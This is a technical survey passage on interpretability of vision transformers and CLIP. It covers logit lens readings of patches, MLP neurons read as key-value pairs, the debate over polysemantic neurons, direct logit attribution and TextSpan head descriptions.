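Joseph took single images, passed every patch through the class layer of an ImageNet ViT, and drew the top class as an emoji. In a photo of a cat sitting in a toilet, the cat patches were classified as a cat and the toilet patches as a toilet, so the result looked like a rough segmentation map. In Vilas and colleagues' data, by contrast, more than half of the background patches were classified as the main object. Both results could be true if patches are classified as what they show when ImageNet has a class for it, and as the main object otherwise. Joseph's examples are too few to settle this, but images with two labelled objects would make a good test.

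The lens also works on the individual updates that layers add to the residual stream. Vilas and colleagues compared each update's top class with the stream's top class afterwards. In early blocks, the stream's top class usually matched neither the attention update's nor the MLP update's, so it was a new combination. In later blocks, the updates influenced the stream more directly. In ViT-B/32, the MLPs' influence peaked in block 11 of 12, the last point at which an MLP's change to a patch can still reach [CLS]. Vilas and colleagues also projected the weights of these layers, which requires no image.

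### Gradient maps and the comparison with probes

A patch can name the right class and still contribute nothing to the prediction. To estimate what each patch could contribute, Vilas and colleagues projected [CLS] onto the classes after block $b$, computed the cross-entropy loss for a chosen class $c$, and took the negative gradient with respect to the attention that [CLS] pays to patch $j$:

$$s_j^{b,h} = -\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{CE}\big(W_U\,x_{\text{cls}}^{b},\, c\big)}{\partial A_{\text{cls},j}^{b,h}}.$$

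A high value means that [CLS] would move towards class $c$ if head $h$ attended slightly more to that patch. Each head and block has its own map, which an analyst can compare with the head's attention to find useful patches to which it gave little attention. In one example, the model mistook an impala for an ibex, and the maps could show separately which patches favoured each animal.

Adding up the maps over heads and blocks gives one map per image. Vilas and colleagues compared this map with the class-specific method of Chefer and colleagues by deleting patches in order of importance and measuring the area under the accuracy curve. When they deleted the least important patches first, where a higher area is better, their maps scored 83.63% and Chefer's scored 84.54%. When they deleted the most important first, where lower is better, their maps scored 41.28% and Chefer's scored 39.29%. Chefer's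 method was slightly better both times, so the advantage of the new maps is that they show heads and blocks separately. ViT-B/32 could lose up to 60% of its least important patches without losing accuracy.

They then repeated the deletion test with linear probes, trained on ten images per class for each layer and token position. In some layers, the probes decoded the class more accurately than the lens did. But ranking patches by probe score did not significantly predict which deletions would worsen the model's performance.

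A probe can use any direction that separates the classes, including directions to which the class matrix gives no weight. For example, one part of a hidden state might match the class directions while another part encodes fur texture in different coordinates. A probe can use both parts and classify more accurately than the lens, although the model's output layer may ignore the texture. The lens can use only directions that affect the output when they occur in the final [CLS] state.

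However, the comparison wasn't quite fair, because it set the probe scores against gradient maps instead of lens scores. Gradients estimate the effect of a change, while probe scores only measure decodability, so gradients had an advantage in a deletion test whatever the quality of the probes. A direct comparison would have ranked patches by their class identifiability. The experiment does show that decodability from a probe is a poor guide to which patches matter.

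### Classifiers trained on blurred and noisy images

The lens can also show how fine-tuning changes a model. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026), Gao, Agarwal and colleagues fine-tuned six copies of ViT-B/16, each on 10,000 ImageNet images with one of three strengths of blur or noise. Accuracy on new blurred images rose from 64.9% for the original model to 75.3% for the copy trained on the strongest blur. Training on one type of corruption hardly changed accuracy on the other.

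The lens was applied to [CLS] after every layer. All the models started with about the same probability for the right class, and those trained on the strongest corruption tended to have a higher probability than the others in the middle to late layers. The right class also first ranked top at an earlier layer in the fine-tuned models, and this shift was larger for blur than for noise.

Gao and colleagues calculated this layer only from images for which a model ranked the right class first at some layer. That selection probably doesn't explain the result, because the fine-tuned models should have kept more of the difficult images, which would tend to make their average layer later. A better objection is that fine-tuning may only have moved the same information into the class directions used by the lens at an earlier layer, without making the model recognise blurred objects any earlier. Linear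 probes on each layer of both models would help test this, since they don't depend on those directions. If the probes also found the class earlier after fine-tuning, the case that the model recognises blurred objects earlier would be much stronger.

### Image tokens inside language models

Some language models accept images. An image encoder, usually a ViT, produces patch states, and a small connector network maps them to the language model's width. The language model then processes them as image tokens together with the words. Its output matrix has a row for every vocabulary entry, so the lens can describe an image token with words that are not ImageNet classes, such as "round".

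In examples from Veikherman and colleagues, tokens on a plate decoded to nothing meaningful until the middle layers, then to "plate", "white" and "round". Tokens on a hat and a bowl decoded to the object's name in the earliest layers, and to "red" and "glass" in later ones. The depth at which objects become readable may therefore vary even within one kind of model.

Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, argued that image tokens should not be compared with the output matrix. They ran about three million short image descriptions through the language model and stored each word's hidden states at eight layers. LatentLens finds the stored states with the highest cosine similarity to an image token and returns the matching words with their sentences. For instance, a patch on a clock tower matched the word "clocks" in a description of a stone tower with gold clocks.

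Across 15 models, LatentLens made 68% of image tokens interpretable, compared with 24% for the logit lens and 32% for comparison with the input word vectors. GPT-5 judged whether tokens were interpretable, and agreed with human annotators in 84.4% of 1,020 cases. The standard was lenient, since only one of five words had to fit, and that word could describe something elsewhere in the image. But leniency can't explain most of the 68%, because LatentLens scored only 11.7% on a model whose connector had barely begun training.

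The logit lens did badly partly because the output matrix predicts the next word. On an image of text that contained the word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch" and the logit lens returned "potato". A tuned lens has the same aim, and Krojer and colleagues found that it helped little or did harm:

| Language model and image encoder | Interpretable with LatentLens | With the logit lens | Change when the logit lens is tuned |
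|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B with CLIP | 72.3% | 34.3% | −9.1 points |
| Qwen2-7B with SigLIP | 74.3% | 10.8% | −3.4 points |
| LLaMA3-8B with DINOv2 | 77.4% | 7.2% | −0.8 points |
| LLaMA3-8B with SigLIP | 62.3% | 7.1% | +1.8 points |

With OLMo and CLIP, the tuned lens improved results in the early layers but lowered them by 31 to 44 points in layers 24 to 31. A likely reason is that captioning models are trained only to predict the words of the caption. This training gives no meaning to the final output at an image position, but the tuned lens is trained to reproduce that output.

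These results don't carry over directly to a plain ViT. In a vision-language model, the image tokens have already been through a complete image encoder, and the language model changes them little. Their cosine similarity to their input often stays above 0.8 up to the middle layers. In a ViT, patch states develop from pixels over the same layers being analysed. The tuned lens's failure on image tokens is a reason to doubt it for ViT patch tokens, since neither kind of token has a trained output. It is not a reason to reject the lens for the [CLS] token of a supervised ViT, which does have one.

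LatentLens needs stored word states in the same space as the image tokens, and a ViT classifier has none. The closest substitute would be to search a collection of patch states from images with labelled regions in the same way. Unlike LatentLens, this method would need labels, as well as the controls that apply to any probe.

### Readable, used, or neither

A lens can only decode a hidden state into classes that have a row in the output matrix. In one of Joseph's images, the lens labelled the centre of a green apple as a bagel. In another, it labelled a cat's patches as a dog before block 9 and as a cat only before block 10. The first error probably comes from forcing a small round patch into one of 1,000 classes. The dog label could reflect a real intermediate step, or it could be the nearest available class for "furry animal". A hidden state may also contain colour, depth and position without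 these changing the class ranking, so failing to decode a property is no evidence that it is absent. Models without a class layer need a substitute for the output matrix. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) cites earlier work that decoded CLIP's intermediate states with a classifier head.

The lens may reveal information that has no effect on the prediction. The clearest case is ViT-B/32, where the lens ranks the right class first for over 60% of the final patch states, even though no final patch state can influence the model's answer.

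The logit lens can also miss information that a hidden state contains. nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a text that used the word "plasma" and then repeated the phrase leading up to it. The model correctly predicted "plasma" the second time, but the lens showed the word only in the very last layers. The earlier layers must have carried the information needed to copy it in a form that the output matrix couldn't decode. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a teaching tool for language models, therefore pairs the logit lens with activation patching, so that a learner who finds "Paris" in a hidden state can move that state into another prompt and see whether the answer changes.

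## Reading MLP weights and single neurons

Researchers can use the output matrix to decode a model's weights as well as its hidden states, and decoding the weights doesn't require running the model on any input. They have mostly applied this to MLPs. In a standard transformer block, the MLP holds about two thirds of the weights, and its output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors that can be decoded one at a time.

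### The MLP as keys and values

The 3,072 entries of the expanded layer inside a ViT-B/16 MLP are called neurons. Neuron $i$ has two weight vectors of its own: a key $k_i$, which is a row of $W_{\text{in}}$, and a value $v_i$, which is a column of $W_{\text{out}}$. Leaving out bias terms, the MLP's formula becomes

$$m = \sum_{i} \mathrm{GELU}(k_i\cdot\tilde x)\, v_i .$$

The key determines which hidden states activate the neuron, and the value is what an active neuron adds to the residual stream. (These are not the keys and values of an attention head.) Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* that the MLP's formula is nearly the same as that of an older design called a neural memory, which puts the coefficients through a softmax. An MLP has no softmax, so hundreds of its neurons can be strongly active at once.

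Take an MLP with two neurons and hidden states of width 2. The keys are $k_1=(3,0)$ and $k_2=(1,-2)$, and the values are $v_1=(1,0)$ and $v_2=(0,1)$. The class matrix has the rows horse $(3,0)$, zebra $(2,2)$ and tiger $(0,3)$. A token with $\tilde x=(1,-1)$ has a dot product of 3 with both keys, and GELU leaves a 3 almost unchanged. For $\tilde x=(1,1)$, the dot products are 3 and −1, which GELU turns into about 3 and −0.16. Projecting onto the classes, without the final LayerNorm, gives:

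| Projected vector | Horse | Zebra | Tiger |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v_1$ | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| $v_2$ | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| MLP output for $\tilde x=(1,-1)$ | 9.0 | 12.0 | 9.0 |
| MLP output for $\tilde x=(1,1)$ | 9.0 | 5.7 | −0.5 |

The first neuron favours "horse" and the second "tiger", but when both are active, the MLP's top class is "zebra", a composite prediction that no single neuron makes.

### Keys and values in language models

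To find out what keys respond to, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer language model, ten per layer. They ran the model on every prefix of every sentence in its Wikipedia training text and kept the 25 prefixes that activated each neuron most. Graduate students then looked for patterns shared by at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every neuron, with an average of 3.6, and the patterns covered 65% to 80% of the prefixes. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were superficial, such as ending in the word "substitutes". In layers 10 to 16, more of them were topics, such as television shows.

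Twenty-five fragments are a tiny sample from a text of over 100 million words, so the patterns describe only a neuron's strongest activations. The study also used only one annotator per neuron and did not compare neurons with random directions, which might have produced some patterns too.

Geva and colleagues multiplied each neuron's value by the output matrix and checked whether the top word was the one that followed the neuron's strongest fragment. This almost never happened in layers 1 to 10, but the rate rose to 3.5% in the upper layers. They compared this with the 0.0004% rate for a random word from the vocabulary, which is too easy to beat because a value that favoured "the" would match far more often. Pairing each key with another neuron's value would be a fairer control. Some individual neurons give stronger evidence. One had "part" as its value's top word, and "part" was the next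 word in 92% of its 50 strongest fragments, as in "owing in large part".

Most predictions combined the contributions of several neurons. A typical input activated 10% to 50% of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word was not the top word of any neuron in it. When a neuron's top word did match the layer's, it was often a very common word such as "of".

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) found that the words a value promotes together often form a recognisable concept. They used this to cut the toxicity of GPT-2's text by almost 50%. This result is better evidence than the annotations, because a meaning that the annotators had only imagined would not help control the model.

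*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) extended the projection to a transformer's other weights, including the keys. A key has to be compared with hidden states, so the method needs a matrix $W_U^{+}$ that undoes the output matrix, meaning that $W_U^{+}W_U = I$. Then

$$k\cdot x = \big((W_U^{+})^{\top}k\big)\cdot\big(W_U\,x\big).$$

The second bracket is the logit lens applied to $x$, with one score per word. The first bracket therefore also has one entry per word, which is how strongly that word's score activates the neuron. The same paper fine-tuned GPT-2 on film reviews and projected the change in its weights onto the vocabulary, which gave words that express opinions about films.

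Like the logit lens, all these projections assume that middle layers share the output's coordinates. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods for language models, calls this assumption their main limitation. It may be why the values in the lower ten layers matched nothing.

### Why keys are harder to read in a ViT

A supervised ViT's MLP value vectors can be projected onto the classes using its class matrix, as the logit lens does with hidden states. The keys can't be read this way because they respond to visual patterns, and there is no vocabulary of visual patterns to project them onto.

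The inverse-matrix trick doesn't solve this. In ViT-B/16, the class matrix has 1,000 rows and 768 columns, so $W_U^{+}$ can exist, and an analyst could rewrite every key as a list of 1,000 class weights. (ViT-L/16 has vectors of width 1,024, more than its number of classes, so the exact inverse can't exist.) But the rewritten key would be informative only if the hidden states it is multiplied with already encode classes. A key in block 3 that responds to fur would probably be rewritten as an odd mixture of animals and carpets. In the first block, an analyst can instead multiply a key by the transposed patch-embedding matrix to get a 16 by 16 pixel pattern, although this ignores what the first attention layer adds.

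Searching for strong activations does carry over, because it doesn't need a vocabulary. The analyst runs the ViT on many images, keeps the patches that activate a neuron most, and looks for something they share. This is less reliable than it is for GPT-style models, because a ViT's attention may have moved the relevant information from the other side of the image, and a cropped patch can then be misleading. It is also best to keep only one patch per image, because otherwise the top 25 may all come from the same image.

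### Class directions in a ViT's weights

Vilas and colleagues left the keys aside and tested the values of seven ViTs. Their class-value agreement score measures how closely any value in layer $\ell$ points towards class $c$:

$$s_c^{\ell} = \max_i\, \cos\big(e_c,\, v_i^{\ell}\big),$$

where $e_c$ is the class's row in the class matrix. They computed it for attention layers too, treating the columns of an attention layer's output matrix as its values. In the deeper blocks, both kinds of layer scored significantly higher than in a ViT with random weights, and the MLPs had the higher peaks.

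Taking a maximum favours MLPs, since ViT-B has 3,072 values in each MLP and only 768 in each attention layer. The larger count alone gives only a small advantage, though. The best match to a class has a cosine of about 0.13 among 3,072 random directions, compared with about 0.11 among 768.

Many values promoted several related classes. These come from block 11 of 12:

| Model | Neuron | Top classes of its value |
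|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 40 | wolf spider, garden spider, barn spider, harvestman, spider web |
| ViT-B/32 | 35 | rifle, revolver, assault rifle, scabbard, holster |
| ViT-B/32 | 33 | strawberry, pineapple, tray, banana |
| ViT-B/16 | 7 | microphone, radio, electric guitar, loudspeaker |
| ViT-B/16 | 21 | guinea pig, beaver, hare, hamster, catamaran |

Vilas and colleagues picked these examples by hand, but all the ones they list for ViT-B/32 have index numbers between 4 and 40, out of 3,072 neurons in the layer, so such values can't be very rare there.

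Values show what a neuron could add, but not whether it is active on the right images. To test this, Vilas and colleagues ran the models and took the five most active neurons for each token. They measured how often the correct class was among the top five classes of those neurons' values, which they called the key-value agreement rate. Five lists of five classes cover at most 25 of 1,000, so chance is no more than 2.5%. The rate peaked in the second-to-last blocks for MLPs and in the last blocks for attention layers. Attention layers generally had higher rates than MLPs, so they seem to promote the right class in more of the tokens, though more weakly.

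In six of the seven models, agreement in the second-to-last MLPs was significantly higher for images that the model classified correctly. In most models, the deeper attention layers showed a smaller difference in the same direction. This doesn't prove that the neurons caused the correct answers, since an easy photo of a spider would activate spider neurons and also be easy to classify by other means. Switching off the matching neurons and rerunning the model would test whether they contributed.

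In these MLPs, only 30% to 50% of the same six models' predictions were composite, compared with at least 68% in the language model. In the remaining cases, the layer's prediction matched that of one of its five most active neurons. For the language model, a match with any neuron in the layer counted. A ViT has far fewer possible outputs, which makes accidental matches more likely, but these would still account for only a few percent of cases. Late MLPs in these classifiers therefore look more like lookup tables than the language model's MLPs do. The attention layers resembled lookup tables less, with over 70% composite predictions even in the last blocks of most models.

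The ViT-B/16 that averages its patch tokens instead of using [CLS] was the exception throughout. It had low class-value agreement and little key-value agreement, and it lacked the link with correct predictions. Vilas and colleagues suggested that it spreads each class over many values. This fits its low score with the logit lens, but they tested only one such model, so the cause could be something else in its training. In a model like this, the MLPs may contribute to the classification even if their values don't resemble classes.

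### Does a neuron have one meaning?

Reading a ViT neuron by neuron makes sense only if single neurons are meaningful units. Neuron 21 in ViT-B/16 is hard to interpret as one, because its value vector promotes both a sailing boat and four small furry animals.

The standard view is that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) calls this widespread in language models, and *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) calls it frequent in vision models. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction across many neurons. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes polysemanticity as an observation and superposition as one of several possible explanations for it. If superposition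 is the right explanation, analysts have to find the directions first, usually with a sparse autoencoder.

In October 2026, Cammarata rejected this explanation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata had helped establish it with work on InceptionV1, a convolutional image classifier with a famous neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now interprets the neuron as detecting a V shape. According to the Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also responds to fox faces and pool tables but not to a dobermann's face.

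The last layer of the original InceptionV1 had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata improved the architecture, retrained the model at the same size on the same data, and judged 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for cars in general, instead of neurons that mixed unrelated things.

Cammarata also studied language models, and estimated from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Qwen's MLPs multiply two signals, so their neurons can be strongly negative or strongly positive, and the two signs can mean different things. In a standard ViT, only the positive pole matters, because GELU's output never goes below about −0.17.

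Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% depends heavily on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation has to be before the analyst ignores it. The figure also can't be compared with the 1.7% of neurons that an earlier project could interpret, as thezvi noted in *I Can See Everything*. The 1.7% came from GPT-2 XL. When Cammarata went back to that model, about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons had one main meaning, according to the Hindustan Times. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay's definition of a single meaning is too loose and that several of its examples still look polysemantic, as IBTimes UK reported in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*.

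Anthropic published a narrower and more precise result in November. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for John, the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, so it has a polysemantic key but a monosemantic value.

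So a neuron can respond to unrelated inputs and still have a readable effect. This is encouraging for ViT analysts, because values are the half of the neuron that the class matrix can decode, at least where a class name fits.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, tested whether weak activations matter. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The paper also reports that most neurons have one dominant function, but that some are truly polysemantic.

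But a small share of a large model is still a lot of neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 language models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each of those neurons were easy to describe, a full account of one prediction would still be very long.

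Neurons may also compare better with sparse autoencoders than the standard view implies. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features. However, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used autoencoders to find curve detectors that were not apparent from single neurons, in the same image model that Cammarata reinterpreted. These findings could both be right, because the readable neurons may not cover everything the network represents.

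### Single neurons in ViTs

None of these neuron studies examined a ViT. Cammarata's image model is convolutional, and the other evidence comes from language models, most of them far larger than ViT-B/16.

There is much less work on ViT neurons. *ReMem* (2025) visualised the ten neurons in an upper MLP that most influenced a ViT's output and found them highly predictive of the class. Visualisations of neurons in the lower MLPs rarely showed a concrete object. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) ran CLIP's ViT-L/14 on pictures of simple coloured shapes and measured how evenly each neuron's activation was spread over the visual features. Some neurons clearly preferred one feature. Others showed no preference, but the features they respond to most may have been missing from such simple pictures. The "register neurons" that produce outlier patches also have an identifiable role. All three studies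 selected neurons that stood out in some way, so they can't show what share of a ViT's neurons have one meaning.

ViT-B/16 has only 36,864 MLP neurons, compared with 307,200 in GPT-2 XL, so a proper audit is well within reach. It should follow these steps:

1. Draw neurons at random from every block. Choosing the ones with tidy pictures would settle the answer in advance.
2. For each neuron, collect patches from the whole range of activations, and leave out outlier patches.
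3. Write a description from half of the images, then test whether it predicts the neuron's activation on the other half.
4. In a supervised ViT, project the value onto the classes and check whether the result fits the description. In early blocks, expect this to fail even for a perfectly clear neuron.
5. Repeat everything with random mixtures of neurons from the same layer. If people can describe those just as well, single neurons are not a special unit in that model.

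## Describing what each component contributes when there is no class layer

Projecting a neuron's value vector onto the classes shows what the neuron could add to a prediction. Researchers can also project the vectors that heads and MLPs actually add for one input, which splits the final score into each component's contribution. This method, called direct logit attribution, requires an output matrix whose rows correspond to named classes. CLIP and DINO lack one, so researchers describe the contributions in those models with phrases or generated pictures instead.

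### Splitting a logit into contributions

*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes direct logit attribution as the logit lens applied to one component at a time. Let $f_k$ be the vectors that add up to the final hidden state: the token's starting vector and the output of every head and MLP. If $e_y$ is the row of class $y$ in the output matrix, then

$$\text{logit}_y = e_y\cdot \mathrm{LN}\Big(\sum_k f_k\Big) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_k w_y\cdot f_k \;+\; e_y\cdot c .$$

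Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the final state's entries, and $g$ and $c$ are the learned scale and shift vectors of the final LayerNorm. The vector $w_y$ is $g\odot e_y$ with the mean of its entries subtracted from each one, which accounts for LayerNorm's mean subtraction. The last term is the same for every image.

The split is exact for a given input, but $\sigma$ depends on all the components, so removing one would change $\sigma$ and the contributions of all the others. Predictions of a removal's effect that treat $\sigma$ as fixed are therefore approximate.

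Suppose a model has hidden states of width 4 and only three components. Let $w_y=(2,0,0,-2)$ for the class "zebra", and let the components add up to $(2,2,-2,-2)$, which has a mean of 0 and $\sigma=2$. Without the constant, the zebra logit is 4.

| Component | Vector | $w_y\cdot f_k$ | Contribution | Logit without it, $\sigma$ fixed | Actual logit without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | (3, −1, −1, −1) | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
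| Head B | (0, 2, 0, −2) | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.83 |
| MLP | (−1, 1, −1, 1) | −4 | −2 | 6 | 5.37 |

Head B gets credit for 2 points, but deleting it costs only 1.17, because the remaining vector is shorter and LayerNorm scales it up.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) applies the split to the difference between two answers' logits. It first checks that the contributions add up to the model's actual logit difference, and finds a mean error of 0.045 in a Qwen model and 0.048 in SmolLM3. This check is also worth running on any new code. In Qwen, 14 heads account for half of the direct effect, but it takes 46 to reach 80%. In SmolLM3, the corresponding numbers are eight and 45.

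An attention head's output is a weighted sum over the tokens it reads from, so its contribution can be split further into one term per source token. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) sums these terms over spans of a prompt to compare two sources of input. In a ViT, the terms form a map over the image patches.

### What the direct split misses

Direct logit attribution credits information only to the last component that wrote it. If an early MLP detects stripes in a patch and a late head copies that information to [CLS], the MLP gets a score of zero because its effect passes through the head.

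The opposite error also occurs. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) studied a four-layer language model and found that six heads in the third layer remove about 90% of what one head in the first layer writes. On average, these six heads cancelled 61% of the early head's apparent contribution to the logits. For four prompts, direct logit attribution credited the early head with favouring the right word, such as "bottom" after "either on the top or on the". But the head's apparent contribution stayed the same when the researchers fed it unrelated text, so it can't have been using the prompt to choose the word. Four other heads with high scores lost them in the same test, as heads that use the prompt should.

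This evidence comes from one head in one small model, and nobody knows how common such erasure is in ViTs. Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging over varied inputs and adding activation patching, which also measures effects that pass through later layers.

### From class rows to phrases

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used vectors from CLIP's text encoder in place of the rows of a class matrix. If $P$ is the image encoder's final projection into the shared space, the direct contribution of head $h$ in block $\ell$, reading from token $i$, is

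$$c_i^{\ell,h} = P\,A^{\ell,h}_{\text{cls},i}\,W_O^{\ell,h}W_V^{\ell,h}\,\tilde x_i ,$$

and its dot product with the text vector of "a photo of a zebra" measures how far it moves the image towards that phrase. They multiplied the final LayerNorm's scaling into $P$ and divided its constant part equally among the terms. Adding the $c_i^{\ell,h}$ over tokens gives one vector per head, and adding them over heads and blocks gives one vector per patch.

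CLIP compares images and text by cosine similarity, which includes dividing by the length of the whole image vector. That length is the same for every phrase, so it doesn't affect which phrase scores highest.

"Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition" tests which components matter by replacing their direct contributions with averages over ImageNet and measuring how well CLIP still classifies images. Replacing the direct contributions of all the MLPs lowered accuracy from 70.22% to 67.04% in ViT-B/16, from 75.25% to 74.12% in ViT-L/14 and from 77.95% to 76.30% in ViT-H/14. Doing the same for all attention layers except the last four also made little difference. The paper therefore concentrates on the last four attention layers, which have 64 heads in total in ViT-L/14. The MLPs can still matter indirectly, because the heads in these late layers use the MLPs' outputs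 as input.

### Finding phrases for a head

Gandelsman and colleagues wanted a short list of phrases that together describe how a head's output varies from image to image. Their algorithm, TextSpan, resembles principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation in a set of vectors, but TextSpan requires each direction to come from a phrase.

1. Run the model on many images and save the head's contribution $c_k$ for each image $k$.
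2. Encode a pool of candidate phrases with CLIP's text encoder, and keep only the part of each text vector that lies in the space of the head's outputs. The main pool had 3,498 descriptions written by ChatGPT.
3. For every phrase, compute the dot product with each $c_k$, and choose the phrase whose dot products vary most.
4. Subtract the direction of the chosen phrase from all the head outputs and all the other phrases.
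5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the list has $m$ phrases.

Step 4 keeps synonyms off the list. Suppose a head outputs $(3,1)$, $(3,-1)$, $(-3,1)$ and $(-3,-1)$ for four images, and the pool contains "red" at $(1,0)$, "crimson" at $(0.9,0.4)$ and "striped" at $(0,1)$. The variances are 9, 7.45 and 1, so "red" comes first. After the subtraction, "crimson" is at $(0,0.4)$ and has a variance of 0.16, while "striped" still has a variance of 1 and comes second.

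These are some of the results for ViT-L/14:

| Block and head | Leading phrases | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|
| 22, head 1 | a semicircular arch, an isosceles triangle, an oval | Shape |
| 22, head 11 | a charcoal gray color, sepia-toned photograph | Colour |
| 21, head 11 | Arizona desert, Alberta, Rio de Janeiro, Cyprus | Location |
| 23, head 10 | six subjects, four people, the number 3 | Counting |
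| 21, head 3 | precise timekeeping mechanism, Canadian lakes, Andorra | Unclear |

Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge that many heads, like the one in the last row, have no single role. This may be because the pool lacks the right phrase, or because several heads have a clear role only in combination. TextSpan returns phrases, and a person then assigns the label. *Pruning the Paradox* (2025) adds a score for how well a head's phrases agree with its assigned label.

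When Gandelsman and colleagues reduced each of the 64 heads to 60 phrases and replaced all other contributions with averages, CLIP still classified 72.77% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 75.25% for the intact model. This is weak evidence for the choice of phrases, because each head's output in this model is limited to 64 dimensions, so almost any 60 independent directions would capture most of it. The ChatGPT phrases also beat both common English words and random vectors at every list length from 10 to 60, which is better evidence.

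### Checking the head roles

A method that doesn't use images supports some of the labels. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) used singular value decomposition to split the matrix $W_O^hW_V^h$ of each head in the same ViT-L/14 into 64 pairs of directions. The head reads from one direction in each pair and writes to the other. The method then expressed each direction as a combination of up to five concepts. For head 7 of block 22, the strongest direction gave "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter". TextSpan had described the same head with winter, spring, autumn and summer scenes. The match is encouraging because the two methods share only the model and its text encoder. However, the newer method is designed to favour concepts that resemble each other, so a coherent list doesn't by itself show that the direction has one meaning.

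Removing heads is a more direct test. The Waterbirds dataset consists of photos of water birds and land birds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land, and CLIP often classifies the bird by its background. Gandelsman and colleagues used the phrases assigned to each head to pick out the location heads by hand, then replaced those heads' direct contributions with averages. The table gives accuracy for the worst combination of bird and background. The row for random heads shows the best result from five attempts with ten heads each.

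| Heads removed | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 47.7% | 37.2% |
| Random heads | 52.3% | 57.7% | 37.0% |
| Location heads | 57.5% | 72.9% | 43.3% |

The phrases clearly helped to find the right heads in ViT-L/14. But choosing ten heads at random already gave a gain of 10 points, so a gain reported without this baseline would be hard to interpret. Removing heads can also help on ordinary tasks. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) reports that removing a single head from CLIP raised its image-retrieval recall by up to 1.2%.

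The split by patch gives a map for any phrase. Gandelsman and colleagues made a map for each image's class name, subtracted the average map over all class names, and applied a threshold to separate the object from the background. On 4,276 ImageNet images with object outlines, the overlap with the true regions was 54.5%, compared with 47.5% for Chefer and colleagues' method, 43.8% for raw attention and 40.6% for rollout. These maps show which tokens the late heads read from, which may not match where the evidence is in the image.

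*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) found little specialisation among the heads of a ViT with 12 heads per layer. Contributions to the class were spread only slightly more unevenly over the heads than over random groups of hidden dimensions. This is evidence against the idea that a few heads contribute most of the total for each image, but heads could still have distinct roles. For example, one head could handle colour and another shape, with both contributing about equally for every image.

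### Neurons that act through later heads

The direct contributions of CLIP's MLPs are nearly constant, so TextSpan can't say much about their neurons. In a follow-up, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, traced what a neuron adds to the patches and [CLS] through the attention heads of later blocks. If the neuron has activation $p_i$ on token $i$ and value vector $v$, its second-order effect is

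$$\phi = \sum_{\ell'>\ell}\sum_h\sum_i \big(p_i\,A^{\ell',h}_{\text{cls},i}\big)\,\big(P\,W_O^{\ell',h}W_V^{\ell',h}\,v\big).$$

The first bracket is a number that depends on the image, and the second is a fixed vector for each head.

In OpenAI's ViT-B/32, these effects were largest for neurons in blocks 8 to 10, just before the attention layers with the largest direct effects. Each neuron had a significant effect on less than 2% of images. Reducing each neuron's effect to a single direction, scaled for each image, caused almost no loss of accuracy.

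An alternative to measuring second-order effects is to replace a neuron's activation with its average and measure the total change in the output. Doing this to all the neurons in layer 9 left ImageNet accuracy at 52.3%, while removing only their second-order effects lowered it to 29.6%. Replacing the activations did less damage because later layers could then compensate for the missing neurons, which researchers call self-repair. The second-order effects therefore show what the neurons normally contribute, while the total change shows how much the model depends on them.

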